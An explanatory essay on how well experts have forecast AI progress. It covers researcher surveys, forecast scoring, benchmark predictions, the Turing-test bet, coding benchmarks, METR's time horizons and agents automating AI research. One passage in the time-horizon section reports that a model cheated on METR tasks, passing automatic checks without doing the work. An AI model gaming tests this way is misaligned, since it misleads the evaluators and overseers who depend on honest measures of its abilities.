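AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the team contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. In 2022 the team wrote to half of the authors from the same two conferences and got 738 replies, a response rate of about 17%. For the third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the team included six conferences and journals, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies, a rate of 15%. Grace has since said that results from a 2024 round should be out soon, in reply to a forum question titled *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results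 to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025).

Low response rates would matter most if respondents had unusual opinions. Grace's team found little sign of this, and only about 8% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when AI would match people. But industry researchers were only 61% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and companies were building the best language models.

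Each respondent gave forecasts for a few tasks. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" version). The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years ("fixed years"). The researchers then calculated a median date in three steps:

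1. They fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero and rises toward 100% as the years pass.
2. They averaged everyone's curves.
3. They found the year in which the average reached 50%.

Averaging respondents' forecasts can produce a median date that none of them would have chosen. If half the respondents think a task is 90% likely within ten years and the other half think it is 10% likely, the average is 50%, so the median is ten years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting distributions to the respondents' answers and averaging them require judgment calls.

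The method also can't produce a median date in the past. In 2023 the team kept all the old tasks on the list, including some that AI could arguably do already. Respondents given the fixed-years version who thought a task was already feasible could only answer 100% three times, the same answer as someone who was sure it would take five years.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, judged which of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table combines some of his judgments with later evidence, and its last two rows are included for comparison with language. Grace's team charted the task medians for 2022 and 2023 but didn't print most of the numbers, so the third column gives each task's 2023 rank among 39 tasks, from soonest to latest.

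| Task | 2016 median | Place in 2023 | Arguably met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | 1st | 2021 | OpenAI's Codex wrote short programs from descriptions |
| Write a history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2nd | 2022–23 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 4th | By February 2023 | Levermore's judgment |
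| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 9th | By 2025 | Judges at WMT preferred a machine to a human translation in 9 of 15 language pairs |
| Provide phone banking as well as human staff | 2024 | 15th | Unclear | Companies use AI for much of their customer service, mostly in text |
| Write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | 26th | Unclear | Sales also depend on fame and marketing |
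| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 24th | Unclear | Robots folded laundry in 2024 demonstrations, but slowly |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | 30th | 2025 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best person scored 90 |

Phone banking shows how hard it can be to decide whether AI has achieved a task. In early 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, with customers about as satisfied as they were with human staff. A year later it was hiring people for customer service again. The survey's milestone covers phone calls rather than typed chats, and requires an AI to handle one-off problems "without annoying customers more than humans". Klarna's results are good evidence that AI can do much of the job, but they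 don't settle whether it meets the survey's definition.

The launch of ChatGPT changed the forecasts less than one might expect. Between 2022 and 2023 the median moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year. Forecasts for the bestselling novel moved much more, by about six years in the fixed-probabilities version. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) also compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later. Many respondents seem to have kept predicting that these tasks were a few years away, regardless of when they were asked.

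### Text came early and laundry came late

By early 2023, AI had achieved more of the language tasks on Levermore's list than respondents had expected, but fewer of the games and robotics tasks, so the early arrival of language was not part of a general trend. Of his 32 tasks, 13 involve language, speech or code, and ten involve games or robots. He used the typical answers to the fixed-probabilities version and allowed an extra year for labs to carry out what was feasible. By that measure, respondents had expected an even chance or better by early 2023 for only one of the 13 language tasks but for five of the ten games and robotics tasks. Levermore judged that AI had achieved six of the language tasks and only one of the games and robotics tasks, winning at poker.

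Part of the difference may come from what labs chose to work on. A well-funded lab could perhaps have beaten the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* if it had tried, and that ability would be enough to meet the survey's definition of "feasible", but Levermore could count only what developers had made public. His judgments are also open to dispute. *Atari early*, a 2020 AI Impacts post, says that AI had already beaten professional testers at all Atari games, years before the survey's median forecast of 2026, while Levermore counts this task as unmet. Counting it as met would raise the total for games and robots to two out of ten, still well behind language.

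Mathematics was further ahead of schedule than language. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match the best Putnam contest entrants in 2050, and a model did so about 25 years early, while the school essay milestone came only three or four years early. They expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2059, and respondents in 2023 still expected this only in 2045. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that AI was proving dozens of new theorems by the summer of 2026. Its author had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She soon decided that the prediction had failed, but when she checked, the case was less clear than she had assumed.

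Like language, other tasks that a machine can do entirely in text tended to arrive early, while tasks that require a body tended to arrive late. Differences in training could explain this pattern. Text is plentiful, and computers can check many answers in mathematics and code automatically, but recorded examples of physical tasks such as folding shirts are much scarcer.

### Scoring a forecast

A median is not a deadline. Someone who gives a task a 50% chance by 2026 also gives it a 50% chance of coming later, so a single early or late arrival is weak evidence that the forecast was bad. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the tasks should arrive after their medians. One way to score a whole set of forecasts is the Brier score,

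BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here N is the number of tasks and pᵢ is the forecast probability for task i. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if AI achieved the task and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Levermore gave the 2016 respondents a score of 0.21 and concluded that they had done fairly well. They would have scored worse if they had put every date 1.5 times further away (0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). But AI achieved ten of the 32 tasks, and a forecaster who had given every task that same 31% chance would have scored 0.215, nearly matching the experts. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. It still shows that they got the overall pace about right but weren't much good at predicting which tasks would come first.

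The school essay shows how much depends on details. The full task was to produce a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade without a plagiarism detector flagging it. The sample question was about whaling's effect on the industrial revolution. The typical answers in the fixed-probabilities version were a 10% chance within 2 years, 50% within 7 and 90% within 15. A gamma curve that fits these answers well is

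F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/4) e^(−t/4),

where t is the number of years after the middle of 2016. It gives 9% at 2 years, 52% at 7 and 89% at 15.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about 6.5 years after the survey, when the curve stood at 48%. The survey's definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work, so the essay was arguably feasible by late 2021, when the curve stood at about 40%. Both dates are close to what these respondents expected. But the combined median from both versions of the question was 9.6 years, or early 2026, which is three or four years later than those dates.

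Levermore counted the essay milestone as unmet in February 2023. The next month OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned a 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, and that the older GPT-3.5 had earned a 4. Two essays make up about 40% of the grade on that exam, so it is hard to earn high grades with bad essays. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 looked for copied text, which ChatGPT's essays mostly did not contain. In April 2023 the company Turnitin added a tool that looks for AI writing. If such tools count as plagiarism detectors, the task became harder after AI had arguably achieved it.

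Levermore simplified the forecasts by using only the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, usually rounding down, so the essay's forecast became 10% instead of about 40%. If the essay counts as unmet, rounding makes the experts look better, since it adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 to the sum instead of 0.16. If it counts as met, rounding makes them look much worse, adding 0.81 instead of 0.36. With the rounded forecasts, the experts' overall score across 32 judgments is 0.21, which is fairly good. The judgments on the essay and translation are debatable, however. Counting the essay as met would raise the score to 0.24, and counting translation as met too would raise it to 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

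Another mistake is to score only the tasks whose outcomes are already known. Suppose ten tasks all have a median forecast of 2026. Someone who checks in 2020 can score only the ones AI has already achieved, all of which came earlier than forecast. The experts will therefore look too cautious, even if their forecasts were excellent. *Atari early* similarly warns against reading much into the first few results.

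The wording and framing of a question can affect forecasts more than what the respondents know. Respondents to a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) predicted when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which could be well after a lab was first able to achieve it. In the 2016 survey, respondents who were asked how long it would be until AI had an even chance of writing a top-40 song said ten years. Those who were asked for the probability that it would happen within ten years typically said 27.5%, although 50% would have matched the first group's answer.

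The effect is larger for general AI. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities version of the question, and within 34 years in the fixed-years version. The combined date was 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, which sounds like almost the same milestone, it was 2116. These differences make the surveys a poor guide to exact dates, but they do show that researchers expected translation well before surgery.

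### Exam scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid many arguments about wording, because the forecaster predicts a score on a fixed test by a fixed date. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict progress on several tests. One was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Another was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on MATH.

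The forecasters predicted scores of about 57% on MMLU and 13% on MATH for June 2022, but the actual scores were 68% and 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected about 50% on MATH until 2025, so the field made four years of predicted progress in one. Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that he had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters, and he thought most of his colleagues had expected less than he did.

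The forecasters missed badly partly because the forecasting website limited how much uncertainty they could express, as one of them explained in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*. He thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. But he was fairly sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt's forecasts were much better the following year. The June 2023 result for MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle of his predicted range. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the professional forecasters' range included the MATH result, but the MMLU result fell far outside it, even though they made their predictions a month after he published his. Two tests are too few to show that he had learned to forecast AI, but they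 show that the errors of 2022 were avoidable.

Experts have continued to underestimate progress since then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one edition of the test. Later editions may be harder, so the 2030 forecast could still prove correct.

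### A bet on the Turing test

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000, to go to charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet is the oldest well-known wager on machine conversation, and it is still open. Kapor argued that human conversation depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine couldn't get from text. His argument is close to the claim that language understanding is AI-complete, meaning that a machine would need the rest of human intelligence first.

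Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on demanding rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by typing, for two hours per interview. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much shorter test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each round, a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then chose which was the person. Some of the 284 participants were students and others were recruited online. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time without that role. They chose Weizenbaum's ELIZA 23% of the time.

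GPT-4.5 easily met the standard Alan Turing set in 1950, when he predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Judges identified GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time when it was playing its role. Critics of such tests say that five minutes of small talk reveals little, and that ELIZA's result shows some judges were easy to fool. That result does suggest that many judges were guessing or asking poor questions, but poor questions alone can't explain why they chose GPT-4.5 over real people so often.

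GPT-4.5 might still have lost Kurzweil's bet, because a longer conversation gives a judge more chances to notice something suspicious. If a judge has a 5% chance of noticing something in any five minutes, the chance over two hours, or 24 such stretches, is 1 − 0.95²⁴, about 71%. A machine that is nearly perfect for five minutes can therefore fail a longer test most of the time. The 2025 result shows that a machine can chat like a person, which Kapor's argument made seem unlikely, but his bet requires the machine to keep this up under expert questioning.

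### Where researchers put their own job

The surveys also asked about four whole occupations: truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. In 2016, respondents expected AI researchers to be the last of the four that machines could replace. The median forecast was 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. For surgeons, the medians were between 31 and 46 years.

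In 2023, respondents still expected AI researcher to be the last of the four occupations to be automated, although the typical estimate in the fixed-probabilities version had fallen by about 22 years since 2022. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own job. They may be right that research is unusually hard to automate, but people also know the difficulties of their own work better than they know those of other jobs.

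Experts' forecasts for individual research tasks were much earlier than their forecast for the whole job of an AI researcher. In 2023 they gave AI at least an even chance of downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help by 2028. They expected AI to replicate a published machine-learning study in 12 years, and to carry out and write up a new one in 19. They also expected machines to outperform people at every task before they could do the job of an AI researcher. Taken literally, those two forecasts are inconsistent, since the job consists of tasks. The late date for the job is therefore weak evidence that AI research needs some ability beyond the tasks that make it up.

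## From text to working programs

Programming matters more for self-improvement than any other ability that grew out of language models. Computer scientists had long doubted that a machine could write working programs from requests in ordinary English. Some thought the machine would need general intelligence to understand the request, and others thought English was poorly suited to programming.

### Programming in plain English

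Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard because a perfect programmer must meet even unstated requirements. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra raised a different objection in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). A formal language has a few simple rules, and following them prevents most kinds of nonsense. In everyday language, people can easily talk nonsense without anyone noticing. Dijkstra thought that Greek mathematics had stalled because it relied on words and pictures, and that symbols now let schoolchildren do what once took genius. He suspected that machines programmed in English or Dutch would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

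One of the problems that OpenAI later wrote to test its models illustrates the difficulty. The task is to add up the odd numbers "in even positions" in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12 if the first position is number 0, as in most programming languages, but 1 if the first position is number 1. The English wording allows either reading, but the problem includes worked examples, and the first settles the matter by giving the answer as 12.

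Dijkstra was right that English is imprecise, but this turned out to be a smaller obstacle than he expected. He guessed that if people could instruct computers only in English, they would need a few thousand years to turn it into a usable formal system. A language model instead writes a program in an existing formal language, such as Python, based on a likely interpretation of the request. The user can run the program, see what it does and ask for a change if the interpretation was wrong. A vague request can produce a program that does the wrong thing, so people still need examples, tests or formal notation where precision matters.

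The claim that programming is AI-hard has held up about as well as the claim about conversation. A system may still need general intelligence to catch every unstated requirement, but models could write useful programs long before they reached that standard.

### Why the step to code was short

Code is text, so a model can learn to predict it in the same way as English. It also tends to come with explanations, since programmers write comments next to their code and discuss it on question-and-answer sites. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) describes a widely used training collection, the Pile, that combines popular software projects with their documentation and posts from Stack Exchange. If a comment reads "sort the customers by age", a model that connects it with sorting will predict the next few lines better than one that doesn't. Training on prediction therefore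 gives a model practice at turning descriptions into programs.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured how well language models could write working programs from English descriptions. They further trained models from OpenAI's GPT family on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub, and called the result Codex. To test it, they wrote a new set of 164 short problems, called HumanEval, because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and an English description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the code on an average of about eight tests per problem.

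With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% and a GPT-3 model of the same size solved none, so fluency in English was clearly not enough. GPT-J, a model half as large trained on the Pile, solved 11.4%, although code from GitHub made up only 8% of its training text. Codex still had trouble with descriptions that strung together many operations or required matching each operation to the right variable.

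Codex did much better with repeated attempts, solving 70.2% of the problems at least once in 100 tries. Chen and colleagues estimated such figures by generating n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that a random k of them would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If two attempts out of 200 are correct, pass@100 is about 75%. A model that is nearly always wrong can thus be quite useful, provided that something can pick out its successes. Tests do this well. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests chose among 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the researchers chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

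Tests also suit training with rewards because a computer can run them millions of times, and essays have no equivalent check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy.

The rest of a programmer's working environment is mostly text too. When a program crashes, the computer prints the line number and the type of error. A model can read this message, look up the relevant documentation, change the code and run it again. It needs only a way to type commands and read the output. Developers call a model that chooses its own next steps in this way a coding agent.

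### Repairing real software

HumanEval problems are a few lines long and involve nothing outside the function. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023, is much closer to ordinary programming. It gives the model a real open-source project and a description of a bug or missing feature, usually in a user's own words. The model has to find the right files among perhaps thousands, change them, and pass the project's tests.

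The best model in the original experiments solved about 2% of the tasks. The top score was about 75% when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, according to a forum comment in *tdko's shortform*. But by then developers usually reported results on an easier, hand-checked selection of tasks. Anthropic says models went from low single digits to saturating the benchmark, or scoring close to 100%, in two years.

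A change can pass the tests and still not be good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the people who maintain such projects would reject about half of the changes that pass, because the code is poor or breaks the project's conventions. Code quality and adherence to conventions are the kinds of unstated requirement Yampolskiy had in mind. The projects are also public, so a model may have seen some of the original repairs during training.

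### Measuring tasks in human time

A benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once they solve nearly everything in it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted a scale that would cover both very weak and very strong models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed using the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an agent spends on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

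The original suite had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial program run 30 times faster by rewriting part of it for a graphics chip.

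METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the researchers turn results into a horizon. They fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the procedure:

1. Three programmers complete a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes. The task's length is the geometric mean, (40 × 60 × 90)^(1/3) = 60 minutes. Failed human attempts don't count.
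2. The researchers time the other tasks in the same way and have the agent try each one six times.
3. The agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. The odds of success are therefore 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4.
4. Making a task four times longer divides the odds by four, so k = 1. The odds are even at two hours, so h is two hours.
5. The curve can now fill in lengths that nobody tested. For a one-hour task it gives 1 / (1 + 1/2), or about 67%.

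Real results never fit this neatly, so a program finds the values of h and k that fit best. The 50% is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something besides length makes a task hard for a model.

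### The trend and its error bars

The horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled roughly every seven months over that period. The doubling time then shortened to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, according to ryan_greenblatt (2025) in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

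METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at a doubling time of seven months. Kwa and colleagues had projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. At the newer rate, it would grow from 40 hours to 167 in seven or eight months.

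Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. The suite METR was using then had too few hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of the human times for the new suite are estimates, because paying several experts to spend a week on the same problem is expensive.

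Cheating can matter even more. Automatic tests are a convenient reward, but a model can sometimes pass them without doing the work. METR couldn't give a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert reports a horizon of about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if the researchers leave them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

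*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR hired better programmers for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could affect the doubling time too.

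Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons around 2024 may reflect this easy stretch, but the horizons of 2026 are well past it.

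### Clean tasks and working developers

Unlike most real work, METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score, and they rarely involve other people. When Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", models did worse on the messier ones, though they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks. The newer suite includes some tasks that require judgment, and models were weaker on these. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, for instance, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

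*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own employees' work. It puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap may arise because METR bases its horizons on how long outsiders take. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But neither explanation obviously accounts for his finding that the gap is growing, which is a more serious problem for extrapolating from the chart.

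In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI speeds up real work. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and for each task the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

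The result conflicts less with the time horizons than it appears to. The tasks averaged about two hours. If outsiders need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a two-hour task corresponds to 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, far beyond the 50-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the developers used. The developers spent much of the extra time writing requests, waiting for answers, and checking or correcting them.

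In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. The experiment had become hard to run because many developers wouldn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which it helped most. METR concluded that the results probably understated the speedup and began redesigning the study. The first trial is therefore good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but not about those of late 2026. Developers in that trial also misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which remains a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

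### Whether programming needed language

Computers could write some programs long before language models existed. Microsoft added Flash Fill to Excel in 2013. When a user types an example or two, such as "J. Smith" next to "Jane Smith", it searches for a short program that produces those examples and applies it to the rest of the column. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev, which had learned no English, found faster routines for sorting short lists. It treated programming as a game in which each move adds an instruction and the score depends on correctness and speed. Its routines were added to a standard C++ library.

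These systems show that writing programs doesn't always require language. But they worked on small problems with the kind of exact goal Dijkstra would have wanted. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with length. With only 20 instructions to choose from at each step, there are about 10²² programs of 17 steps, and ordinary software has thousands or millions of lines. A search therefore needs a good way to choose which programs to try, and language models can provide one because they are trained on code that people have already written. DeepMind's FunSearch, also from 2023, used a language model to propose changes to programs, even though its goals were exact mathematical scores. An automatic check kept the best programs.

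A language-free system also needs someone to state the goal formally. This is easy for sorting but harder for a bug report like "the export button isn't working", where figuring out what the user wants is a large part of the job and a complete formal description might be as long as the program.

The evidence on whether a model should learn general English before code is mixed. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting with GPT-3's knowledge of language. It learned faster that way but ended up no better than a model trained from scratch, possibly because they had so much code to train on. But according to *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), the developers of Code Llama, a later model from Meta, found that further training a general language model beat training on code alone for the same budget.

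Neither comparison included a model trained without English, because ordinary code is full of it. From a function named "remove_duplicates" with a one-line comment, a model can learn something about the word "duplicate" as well as about Python. A fairer test would train a model on code with the comments deleted and every name replaced by a meaningless one. That model might still learn to write good code, but users could not make requests to it in English.

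## From programs to AI research

AI researchers work mostly in text and code, so an agent that can repair software can also help build the next language model. By mid-2026, agents were doing a large share of this work at Anthropic and OpenAI while people directed them. This speeds up human researchers but falls short of closing the loop, in which AI would build its own successor without human direction.

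### Six kinds of research work

OpenAI described how its own researchers use agents in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases. For a team that wants its model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes, the phases might look like this:

- Decide: choose this project over others, and give it people and computing power.
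- Design: think of a method, such as extra training on problems with checkable answers, and plan an experiment to test it.
- Build: write the training code and collect the problems.
- Run: start the training, watch it, and fix whatever breaks.
- Analyze: work out whether the model makes fewer mistakes, and why.
- Communicate: tell other teams the result, so that they can use it or object to it.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into categories based on this scheme and found growth in all of them between January and August 2026. In January the agents mainly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output. Measuring output in tokens understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes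 thousands of lines. But OpenAI reports that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Building and running

Agents have made the most progress in writing code. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That figure is a share of lines, so a line that formats a chart counts as much as one that fixes a subtle bug in training. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring, though not all of them agreed.

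Agents also keep experiments running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, and the company estimates it would normally have taken two or three days.

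At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also ask for technical help less often in one of the main internal channels for it. Agents have therefore replaced some of the communication between researchers, but there is less evidence about their role in reporting results or giving feedback.

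Anthropic tests every new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

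The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains Claude. The comparison between models is sounder, because they all started from the same code. But the test has a fixed goal and an exact score, which researchers often lack.

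### Designing and analyzing

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents designed their own research. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Expected scores ranged from what the weak supervisor would get by itself to what the strong model would get after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between those scores in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another, and closed 97%.

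The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but the computing cost only about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The result is impressive, though it didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

For analysis, Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. But reproducing a published result is easier than explaining a new and puzzling one, because the model has a known result to aim for.

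### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether its models could make the small decisions researchers make day to day. Its staff reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Several Claude models then saw the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

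This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers, because the test included only their poor choices. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a model wins 64% of the time against poor moves and 20% against strong ones, and let b be the share of the researchers' moves that are poor. The model beats them overall if

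0.64b + 0.20(1 − b) > 0.5,

which requires b to be above 68%. Most researchers presumably do better than that. The calculation is rough, since many moves are neither poor nor strong.

The 127 strong moves also served as a check on the judge, which evidently didn't favour Claude every time. A more serious weakness is that the judge had the actual results of the researcher's choice but could only estimate what the model's choice would have led to.

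### Interns and leaders

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern still needs a good deal of supervision. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

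By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio measures how long agents run rather than how much they achieve. A researcher who sets four agents on the same problem and discards three of the answers raises the ratio as much as one who gets four useful results. Still, the ratio rose quickly, since agents had run for fewer hours than people worked until June.

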